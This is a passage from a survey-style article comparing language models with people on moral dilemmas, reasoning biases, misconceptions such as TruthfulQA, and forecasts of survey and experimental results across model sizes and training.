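A model's answers can vary with the language of the question. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, sometimes during an emergency, and translated them into seven other languages. They scored models' paragraph-long responses from 1 (strongly against the restriction) to 5 (strongly in favour). GPT-3.5 averaged 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Most models also favoured restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The study didn't survey Spanish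 or Hindi speakers, so these differences don't necessarily reflect their views, and some may come from the automatic translation.

How closely models matched people also depended on the form of the answer. Four people rated 20 of the scenarios. When models gave a number from 1 to 5, none differed significantly from these raters, but when they wrote a paragraph, nine of eleven did, and most of those were more willing to accept restrictions. Four raters are too few to represent any population, and a test this small can easily miss a real difference. Still, the Moral Machine studies rely on one-word choices, and their results might differ if models answered at length.

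### Stories that differ by a few words

Crash dilemmas vary who the victims are. Psychologists have found that people also care about how the harm comes about, for example whether someone pushes a victim or flips a switch. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models respond to such details. The researchers took 62 stories about moral dilemmas and 144 about causes from 24 psychology papers, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. Changing a few words in these stories can change most people's answer.

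The causal stories are partly about norms too. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it, and Billy, who isn't allowed to get on, climbs up anyway. The horse breaks under their combined weight. Both children were necessary for the accident, but people tend to say that Billy caused it, because he broke a rule.

Nie and colleagues labeled people's answers to each story as yes, no or ambiguous, using ambiguous when 40% to 60% said yes. They labeled models' answers the same way and counted how often the two labels matched. The last column of the table uses only the moral stories on which people clearly agreed. It gives the probability that a model leans more towards "yes" on a story where people accept the act than on one where they reject it.

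| Model | Causal stories matched | Moral stories matched | Accepted act ranked above rejected act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | 31% | 19% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 37% | 27% | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on example answers | 38% | 32% | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5, with reinforcement learning added | 41% | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 42% | 0.74 |
| Always the most common category | 35% | 47% | 0.50 |

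Larger models generally matched people better, but the differences between models are often smaller than the margins of error, which are 6 to 9 percentage points. Nie and colleagues stress the comparison between Curie and the first GPT-3.5 model, but those models differ in training on example answers as well as in size. GPT-4 stated its category directly, while the researchers calculated the other models' answers from probabilities, and they warn against comparing results from the two methods.

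People were divided on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that called every story ambiguous would match people's judgments on 47% of them (bottom row), more than GPT-4 did. The larger models look better in the last column. They could often tell which acts people accept and which they reject, and failed mainly to recognise which stories divide people. This result is rough, though, because people accepted the act in only 23 stories and rejected it in only 10.

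Reinforcement learning from human feedback had mixed effects on how closely the models matched people. Between the two GPT-3.5 models, agreement rose slightly on causal stories but fell by 12 points on moral ones. The average gap between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of people who said yes grew on both, from 0.31 to 0.41 on causal stories and from 0.30 to 0.51 on moral ones.

Nie and colleagues also tried to recreate the variety of human opinion by having a model answer as 25 different characters and averaging the results. This lowered the error on causal stories from 0.41 to 0.31 but raised it slightly on moral ones, from 0.30 to 0.33. A single added sentence, "James is a consequentialist", raised agreement on moral stories by 8 points, as much as the step from Babbage to Curie. (A consequentialist judges acts by their results.)

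The type of effect measured in the Moral Machine study also shows which details swayed the models. People were more accepting of harm when the person causing it also saved their own life. The smaller GPT-3 models shared this tendency, but the larger models did not. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to accept harm caused by personal force, such as pushing someone. No model clearly shared people's view that harm is more acceptable as a side effect than as a means. Overall agreement with people can therefore rise with model size while particular intuitions appear, disappear or never develop.

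Small and large models also seem to disagree with people for different reasons. Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain some of their answers that differed from people's. Curie misstated the facts of the story in 8 of 10 causal cases and 3 of 10 moral ones, while GPT-4 misstated them in none of its 20 cases. GPT-4 understood the stories but weighed them differently from people. The sample is small, but the finding fits the Moral Machine results, in which the first benefit of size was that models responded to the content of a dilemma at all.

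### Doing nothing and saying no

In *MoCa*, the larger models tended to reject an action even when it would save more people than it harmed. People have this *omission bias* too, judging harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the strength of this bias in models and people.

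An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the first two studies. In the first, models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, endorsing inaction more often than people did when the benefits of an action conflicted with a moral rule. The second study, with 490 participants, found this stronger bias again.

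The second study also varied the wording, so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Someone who would divert a runaway trolley should say yes to "Do you pull the lever?" and no to "Do you leave the lever alone?" All the models except GPT-4o leaned towards "no" with either wording. A model that leaned strongly enough would answer no to both questions and contradict itself. People showed no such lean, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

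In omission bias, models go further in the direction that people already lean, much as GPT-4 did in preferring humans over pets. The lean towards "no" has no human counterpart. It resembles the small models' habit of choosing by label, although the models here were capable commercial assistants. If every question in a test asks whether to act, a model that prefers the word "no" will appear to have an omission bias, so researchers need to ask both whether to act and whether to refrain before they compare a model with people.

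## Where people are reliably wrong, do larger models follow them?

Some questions, unlike moral dilemmas, have a correct answer that most people miss. A model can't give both the correct answer and the common one, so these questions make it easier to see which one models move toward as they get larger.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The problem comes from the *cognitive reflection test*, three short puzzles that psychologists use to see whether people check an answer that comes quickly to mind.

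In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave 150 new versions of the puzzles to OpenAI's models and to people. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full on day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance between each model's mix of answers and people's.

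| | Correct | Tempting answer | Other errors | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 15% | about 5% | about 80% | 0.73 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 Davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 26% | 0.40 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.58 |

The smaller models mostly failed to understand the puzzles. Nearly all their correct answers came from repeating a number in the question, which happens to solve one of the three types. Davinci-003 was the closest to people, although it gave the intuitive wrong answer more often than they did. GPT-4 solved more of the puzzles than people did, which left it about as far from them as Curie. A model that solved every puzzle would match only the 38% of human answers that are correct.

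The same pattern appears in questions without arithmetic. Hagendorff and colleagues also wrote 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. They counted a model as fooled only if it gave the relevant fact correctly when asked about it separately. People were fooled by 64% of these questions and Davinci-003 by 72%, while the two ChatGPT models pointed out the false assumption in 74% and 88%.

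Exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. Another version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), reports that the first ChatGPT model answered 79.5% of all 200 tasks correctly, while the figures above imply about 63%. It also reports that BLOOM gave tempting answers to 56% of the tasks and LLaMA to 63%, so the errors weren't limited to OpenAI's models.

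### New wording is not a new puzzle

Rewording a puzzle keeps a model from recalling the answer, but the model can still learn a method for solving puzzles of that type. When Hagendorff and colleagues put seven solved doubling puzzles in the prompt, Davinci-003's accuracy on that type rose from 12% to 92%. It needed only to subtract one from the number of days. ChatGPT may have learned similar methods in training. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring that new items differ in substance from published ones. A puzzle about a doubling colony of bats probably fails this standard, because it is the same problem as the original about a doubling patch of lily pads.

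*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses less familiar problems generated from a formal theory of human reasoning. In one type of error the theory covers, people are told that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They are also told that Sally has a king. About 60% conclude that Mary has an ace, because the king fits the first possibility. But the second possibility could be true instead, even though Sally has a king.

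Richardson and colleagues tested 38 models, the newest from early 2025, on 383 computer-generated problems where the theory predicts that people will commit a fallacy. The problems had invented subjects, such as the properties of alchemical substances. On average, the models gave a logically valid answer 40.6% of the time, and models that users rated more highly did no better. But the higher-rated models tended to have a larger share of errors that matched the predicted human fallacy (ρ = 0.36). Among 19 models with estimates of training compute, the correlation between this share and compute was 0.49.

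The result is only suggestive. The overall rate of human-like fallacies did not rise measurably with the ratings, and the human answers to these 383 problems come from the theory's predictions rather than a survey. The marking also accepts any statement that follows from the premises, so a model can score well by concluding very little. The team capped reasoning models at 2,400 tokens of thinking, and they might do better with a higher limit.

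GPT-4 almost never made the bat-and-ball error, but it made other human-like errors more often than GPT-3 did. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) tested three generations of GPT on 61 problems based on the same theory. Human-like fallacies rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4.

### Seven years of bad luck

People can also be wrong because they have heard something false many times. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck.

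| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The first column shows a well-known example of inverse scaling. The last column shows that this pattern comes partly from the scoring, which counts "no comment" and irrelevant facts as true. Larger models gave fewer empty answers and more false ones, but their share of answers that were both true and useful did not fall below the smallest model's.

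The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on that model and keeping those it did not consistently get right. On the other 380, the average truth score fell from 0.38 to 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters and then rose slightly, to 0.28. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that was not used to select questions, also gave fewer true answers with scale, falling from 43.6% for its smallest model to 26.8% for its largest. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Imitation of false claims in the training text is therefore a good explanation for much of the decline.

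That is different from moving towards the average person, because Lin and colleagues chose beliefs that some people hold, without measuring how many. Their one human participant, who could search the internet, gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions.

In results that Lin and colleagues added, truthfulness on a multiple-choice version of their test rose again at the largest sizes in three newer model families. One family was a set of Anthropic models given extra training to answer as if prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, the Anthropic models still became less truthful as they grew larger.

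*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares 63 base models from 16 families and finds that truthfulness on TruthfulQA typically falls with size and then recovers. The turning point ranges from about 120 million parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. Phi and Qwen3, whose developers selected their training data more carefully, show no decline at any size tested. The turning points are rough estimates. Pythia's is 3.5 billion parameters, but the interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. The TruthfulQA questions have also been public since 2021, so some newer models may have learned the answers.

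*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on TruthfulQA rises with size in every family of recent small models it covers. The smallest models still tend to choose common misconceptions. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 22.4%, below the about 26% expected from guessing.

### A prize for getting worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes. The organisers attributed the worse performance on one winning task to models imitating undesirable patterns in human text. That task tests *modus tollens*, the rule that if P implies Q and Q is false, then P is false. For example, from "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog",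 it follows that John doesn't have a pet.

In the model families tested during the contest, small models were right nearly 100% of the time and large ones nearly 0%. The people who checked a sample of the items gave the correct answer 98.8% of the time, so the large models were not following the majority on these items. They could still have learned the mistake from people, who often misapply this rule. The small models' high scores are not clear evidence of logic, because "yes" is the correct answer to every item and a model with a habit of saying yes would get full marks.

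GPT-4 later got almost every item right. The two largest versions of Google's PaLM also improved on the next size down, though the largest remained less accurate than the smallest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports such reversals on six of the eleven prize tasks. It also reports that including one solved example in the prompt made the trend on every task U-shaped or flat.

McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious, because on three tasks that others had called U-shaped, the larger PaLM models were still worse than the small ones. In one of the three, the model has to give a familiar saying a new ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". GPT-4 scored below chance on it, and lower than every GPT-3 model. People find this task easy, so the error comes from memorised text rather than a human bias. Ameya Prabhu, one of the organisers, also says in *Bigger, Not Necessarily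 Better*, in Communications of the ACM, that performance improved again in larger models on only some of the tasks.

### Believable but invalid

Many people agree that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer agree that if all students read, and some people who read are professors, then some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form, since the readers in the second premise need not be students. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on people's logic a *content effect*.

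*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of PaLM 2, on newly written problems. On arguments like these, people and every model did better when the logically correct answer matched what people already believe. The arguments that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models.

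Lampinen and colleagues also used psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is a minimum age for alcohol. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, but the subject matter affected them more than it affected people.

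By late 2025, some models had almost no such errors left. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. They measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when they conflict. These are some of the results:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Belief bias, in points |
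|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 51.9% | +20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 59.2% | +46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 64.3% | +12.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 68.4% | −13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 69.8% | +31.6 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 99.5% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 99.6% | +0.9 |

The weaker models' bias scores are hard to interpret. The measure counts conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, which puts three-quarters of the arguments in that category. The published counts imply that a program that rejected every argument would show a belief bias of +52 points, and one that accepted every argument would show −52. The 3-billion-parameter Llama accepted only 16% of the valid arguments and Gemma accepted 93%, so much of their apparent bias, in either direction, may come from a preference for one answer.

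The best models avoid this problem because they make so few mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same verdict about 99% of the time when invented words replaced the real ones, so it probably wasn't relying on belief or remembered examples. Size doesn't explain the success of Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-OSS, which has less than a third of the parameters of the largest Llama tested.

Some researchers now treat content effects as a fault to remove. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that scores systems by

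score = accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + CE)]

where CE is the size of the content effect. At any given accuracy, a CE of 1 lowers the score by 41%.

### Size or training?

In the cognitive reflection results, human-like errors rise and then fall. Size is a plausible cause of the rise, since a model has to understand a puzzle before it can be misled by it. The fall is harder to attribute to size. According to OpenAI, the first ChatGPT model was made by fine-tuning Davinci-003 for chat, so the two are probably similar in size, yet the share of tempting wrong answers dropped from 80% to 15%.

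Part of the change came from written reasoning. ChatGPT's first version worked through 97% of the puzzles step by step, while Davinci-003 just answered. When Hagendorff and colleagues told Davinci-003 to use algebra, its share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but most of its new answers were wrong in other ways. When they told GPT-4 to answer without explanation, it was still right 88% of the time, so written reasoning can't be the whole cause. Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate, as it does on some tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025).

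Post-training doesn't always reduce human-like errors either. Davinci-003 fell for most of the traps even though OpenAI had already trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models, including a greater tendency to accept believable conclusions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that models' biases depended mostly on their pretraining, even when researchers fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions. Amin's results for base models suggest that pretraining also matters most for misconceptions, because model families with better training data avoided the decline without needing larger models.

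To separate these causes, researchers need to test more than one kind of error in models whose size and training vary independently. *CogBench* (2024) partly does this by applying ten measures of behaviour from seven classic experiments on learning and decision-making to more than 35 models, including many variants of LLaMA-2.

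## Do larger models predict human answers better?

A model that solves the bat-and-ball puzzle could still predict that most people will say 10 cents. Such predictions would be useful to social scientists, who could try out a survey or experiment on a model before paying real participants. Scaling has a good chance of improving these predictions, since pretraining consists of predicting what people write.

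### Surveys, laboratory choices and later life

The controlled suite of 85 models that Ziems and colleagues tested, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, made three kinds of prediction.

| Human data | What the model sees | What it predicts | Fit of error to compute (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 17 countries and regions | A group's region, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and type of settlement | How the group's answers divide among the options | 0.85 |
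| Psych-101, transcripts of psychology experiments | The instructions and a participant's choices and rewards so far | The participant's next choice | 0.97 |
| Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that followed the same people from 1986 | A person's earlier answers | The person's answer in 2019 | 0.88 |

Error fell with compute on all three. The r² values measure how closely the results follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, not how steep the line is. Still, the models had seen only web text and had not been trained to answer surveys or play laboratory games, so they must have learned some of what these forecasts require from ordinary pretraining.

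In the largest group of experiments in Psych-101 (44%), people earn points by repeatedly choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Psychologists call many of these *bandit* tasks, after slot machines. A participant might press T and get 80 points, then press P and get 61, and the model has to predict the next key. Other experiments test how people learn associations, or which shortcuts they take when making decisions.

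### Countries that appear less often in the text

Among the 35 released base models, general capability predicted forecasting errors well for some places and poorly for others. Benchmark scores explained 60% of the variation in models' errors for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues suspected that the training text caused this difference. They counted the names of ten large cities from each place in a sample of a billion tokens, and found 27,107 mentions for Canada and 761 for Myanmar. Across the regions, the number of mentions had a rank correlation of 0.8 with how well capability predicted the errors. Mentions can't explain everything, though, because Pakistan's cities appeared almost five times as often as Myanmar's, yet capability predicted errors slightly less well for Pakistan.

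Ziems and colleagues conclude that forecasts for underrepresented populations will improve more slowly. The evidence for this is mixed, since a weak link between accuracy and general capability doesn't show that improvement is slow. In the controlled suite, the error for Myanmar followed compute closely (r² = 0.9). Both results could hold if model families differ in how much of their training data is about Myanmar and general benchmarks don't reflect that difference. More compute would then improve a given developer's forecasts, but a more capable model from another developer might be no better.

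The errors are still large. Even for India, where forecasts were best, the lowest average KL divergence of any released model was 0.23, about half the figure for Myanmar.

### How far away is a perfect forecast?

Ziems and colleagues fit a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. If −0.25 is the exponent, that factor is 10^−0.25, or 0.56, and the error never reaches zero. The estimate that Myanmar's divergence would approach zero with 83 times the compute is instead based on subtracting 0.25 from the divergence for every tenfold increase.

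| Compute | Divergence on a straight line | Divergence under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |

The two curves are close for the first tenfold increase in compute, and the controlled suite covers only two such increases, so its data may not distinguish them well, but their practical implications are very different. Under the power law, a third of the error remains at 83 times the compute, and reducing the divergence to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute. Both calculations also apply a slope from small models to a released model with a different architecture and training text.

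For the other two tasks, Ziems and colleagues convert loss into accuracy. In one bandit experiment, the best released model correctly predicted 72% of choices, and they estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times as much compute. This estimate assumes that people's choices are regular enough to predict with 90% accuracy.

Forecasts of people's later lives improve far more slowly. The best model was right 65% of the time, and another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much compute. Ziems and colleagues estimate a maximum accuracy of 77%, which is roughly the value of their fitted line at zero loss. Some changes in people's lives are unforeseeable, so the loss can't reach zero and the real maximum on this trend is probably lower.

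### Choices that compute did not make predictable

The slope was zero in one Psych-101 experiment, a bandit task with correlated rewards, so participants could use what they learned about one option to guess the value of others. If payoffs rose from the first option to the third, for example, a person might skip ahead to the eighth. The four experiments with the best fits were also bandit tasks, but their options paid out independently and the payoffs didn't drift. Ziems and colleagues suggest that people and models use different shortcuts to find the hidden pattern when rewards are correlated.

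Models also did poorly at predicting risk aversion. Many people would take a sure $45 over a coin flip for $100, although the coin flip is worth $50 on average. A model can learn the arithmetic without learning how much people dislike the gamble. Ziems and colleagues also note that one person's attitude to risk can change between sessions, which would limit how accurately any model could predict it. Without a noise ceiling for these choices, we can't tell whether a flat trend comes from the models' shortcomings or the participants' inconsistency.

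In seven experiments, including the risk experiment and Hebart's odd-one-out task, accuracy barely rose as loss fell. These seven and the correlated bandit make up about a third of the experiments, and Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve predictions in them. That conclusion seems too strong for five of the seven, because their loss fell significantly with compute. When people's choices split 60/40, a model can predict the split more closely without changing which option it ranks first, so its loss can fall while its accuracy stays the same.

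Flat trends could also arise because a model misreads the prompt or because web text contains little information about the people in the experiment. To test these explanations, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion on Psych-101 itself. They then looked at five experiments where scale had helped little and two where it had helped a lot.

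After fine-tuning, larger models did better on the two experiments where they had already done better before it, so there was enough training data to detect an effect of size. They also did better on one of the other five, a bandit task with psychology students from Arizona. The weak trend on that task before fine-tuning probably reflected a mismatch between web text and the participants. On the remaining four, including those on correlated rewards and risk, size still made no significant difference. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of improvement on those four, but the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so much larger ones could behave differently.

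### A score for twenty datasets

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested a broader set of forecasts in *SIMBENCH*. Its 20 datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, risky choices and the Moral Machine, with participants from more than 130 countries. The researchers tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters. They used the probability that base models assigned to each option, and asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages.

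If p is the distribution of people's answers to a question and q is the model's forecast, the score is

S = 100 × [1 − TV(p, q) / b]

where TV is the total variation distance and b is the average distance between people's answers and an even split over the options, taken across the whole dataset. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a model that always predicts an even split averages 0.

Averaging b over the dataset greatly changes the scores for questions that divide people. Suppose people split 60/40 and a model predicts 100/0. The model's prediction is 0.4 away from people's answers, while an even split is only 0.1 away. Using this question's own b of 0.1 would give a score of 100 × (1 − 0.4/0.1), or −300. Using 0.335, the average b for the benchmark's questions about general populations, gives −19.

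| Forecast | Score when people split 60/40 | Score when people split 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | −19 | 85 |
| 50/50 | 70 | −34 |

An even split scores well on divided questions but loses those points again where people agree.

The highest overall score was 40.8, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Its forecasts were 0.19 away from people's answers on average, compared with 0.35 for an even split. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. These are some of the results by size:

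| Model | Parameters | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 5.5 | 18.3 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points. That fits the tuned Llama models, which gained roughly 16 to 18 points per tenfold increase. It doesn't fit the tuned Qwen models, which gained 14 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters but only 7 more by 72 billion, or Gemma, which gained nothing between its two largest sizes.

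Base models improved much less with size, and in two families scores fell at the largest size. Llama's decline may be an artefact of compression. To save memory, the team compressed the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model more heavily. In a check on the tuned 8-billion version, that much compression lowered the score by about 3 points, which matches the size of Llama's decline.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with reasoning (39.5) than without it, and asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. More reasoning effort raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation is a poor way to predict answers that people give by rule of thumb. Across eight models, scores correlated much more strongly with results on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94)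 than with results on competition mathematics (r = 0.48). Ziems and colleagues likewise found that knowledge mattered more than programming or multi-step reasoning.

Models did best on ordinary survey questions and worse on choices, including gambles and moral dilemmas. Asking about a specific group instead of the general population lowered the leading models' scores by 1 to 5 points. Scores fell most, by almost 10 points, for groups defined by how religious they were, and by less than 2 points for groups defined by gender or age. These figures overstate how hard it usually is to predict a group's answers, because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most.

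### Consensus and disagreement

Instruction tuning improved scores on questions where people mostly agreed but lowered them where people were closely divided. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased (r = −0.94) and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8. On a two-option question, that is roughly a 76/24 split, so a 60/40 split is well within the range where tuning lowered scores.

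Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two effects. Tuned models follow the instructions better, which added an estimated 6.5 points, but they also concentrate their forecasts on a few options, which subtracted 1.7. The researchers trace the second effect to reinforcement learning, which, unlike pretraining, lets a model do well by concentrating on one good answer.

The advantage of base models on divided questions may not show that they have learned where people disagree. An even split also gets closer to people's answers as those answers become more divided, and the best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so some base models may do well on these questions because their forecasts are vague. Hu and colleagues also used option probabilities for base models but stated percentages for tuned ones, so the difference in method may have affected the comparison. Later evidence also favours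 base models, however. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that assistant training made models worse at predicting people in Psych-201, a newer collection of behavioural experiments.

Training on human choices can also improve forecasts. Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on Psych-101, scored 8.5, above the base model's 1.2 but below the ordinary tuned version's 16.6. The Psych-101 fine-tuning helped mainly on questions that divide people. Minitaur, the 8-billion-parameter counterpart, forecast better than Centaur, scoring 14.5.

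### Predicting what an experiment will find

Experimenters usually want to know what difference a treatment makes, so a model's predictions of treatment effects need to be tested separately from its predictions of people's answers. Suppose 70% of one group get vaccinated, and 75% of another group do after seeing a message. A model that predicts 10% and 15% is 60 points off on both rates but gets the message's 5-point effect exactly right, while a model that predicts 72% for both groups is within 3 points on each rate but misses the effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this general point in its title.

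In early results, GPT-4 predicted experimental effects much better than GPT-3.5. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts.

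GPT-4 also did well on a much larger set of studies. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used it to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they remained accurate for studies that weren't public when its training data ended. An earlier version of the paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects.

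But GPT-4 overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by Steve Bickley. The high correlation doesn't reflect this error. GPT-4 could help a researcher choose the more promising of two messages, but a researcher who used its forecasts to set a trial's size would recruit far too few people.

Newer models predict the size of effects better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the public plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the effects directly. She used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The table covers 862 effects, measured in standard deviations, from 21 papers released since May 2026.

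| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Some of this error comes from chance in the studies, which no forecaster could predict. Where Vivalt could subtract that chance error, Astra's error was 0.0145, less than half the 0.0323 for the average of the other papers. More capable models tended to do better, but most of the improvement came after GPT-5.1, and the differences among the newer models are small and not always statistically significant. The models' sizes are secret, so these results show at most a trend with capability, not size. The models also gave useful estimates of their uncertainty. For all but GPT-5.1, between 75% and 83% of the results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

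Reasoning had mixed effects here too. On the same 21 papers, lowering the reasoning effort and output limit raised the error by about 9% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but made no clear difference for the other three models.

Results were less encouraging when *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used models to stand in for participants in two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. The models misestimated vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and the effects they implied for the promotions varied erratically. Fine-tuning on data from a pilot corrected the rates, but the models then reproduced the pilot's effects rather than those in the rest of the sample. Their errors were indistinguishable from those of forecasts made without any model.

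Two trials are too few to overturn Vivalt's results, and the vaccination study also used models differently. It built its effects up from simulated individuals, whereas Vivalt's models estimated each effect directly. On opinion surveys, GPT-4o was similarly much better at describing a distribution of answers than at reproducing it one respondent at a time. Simulated individuals may do better when the outcome is a survey answer and the training data are broader. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model, with 14 billion parameters, improved its match with people's responses by 36%.

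### Forecasts and a model's own judgments

None of these results shows that larger models share the judgments they predict. SimBench prompts models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option, and Vivalt prompts them to estimate the size of an effect.

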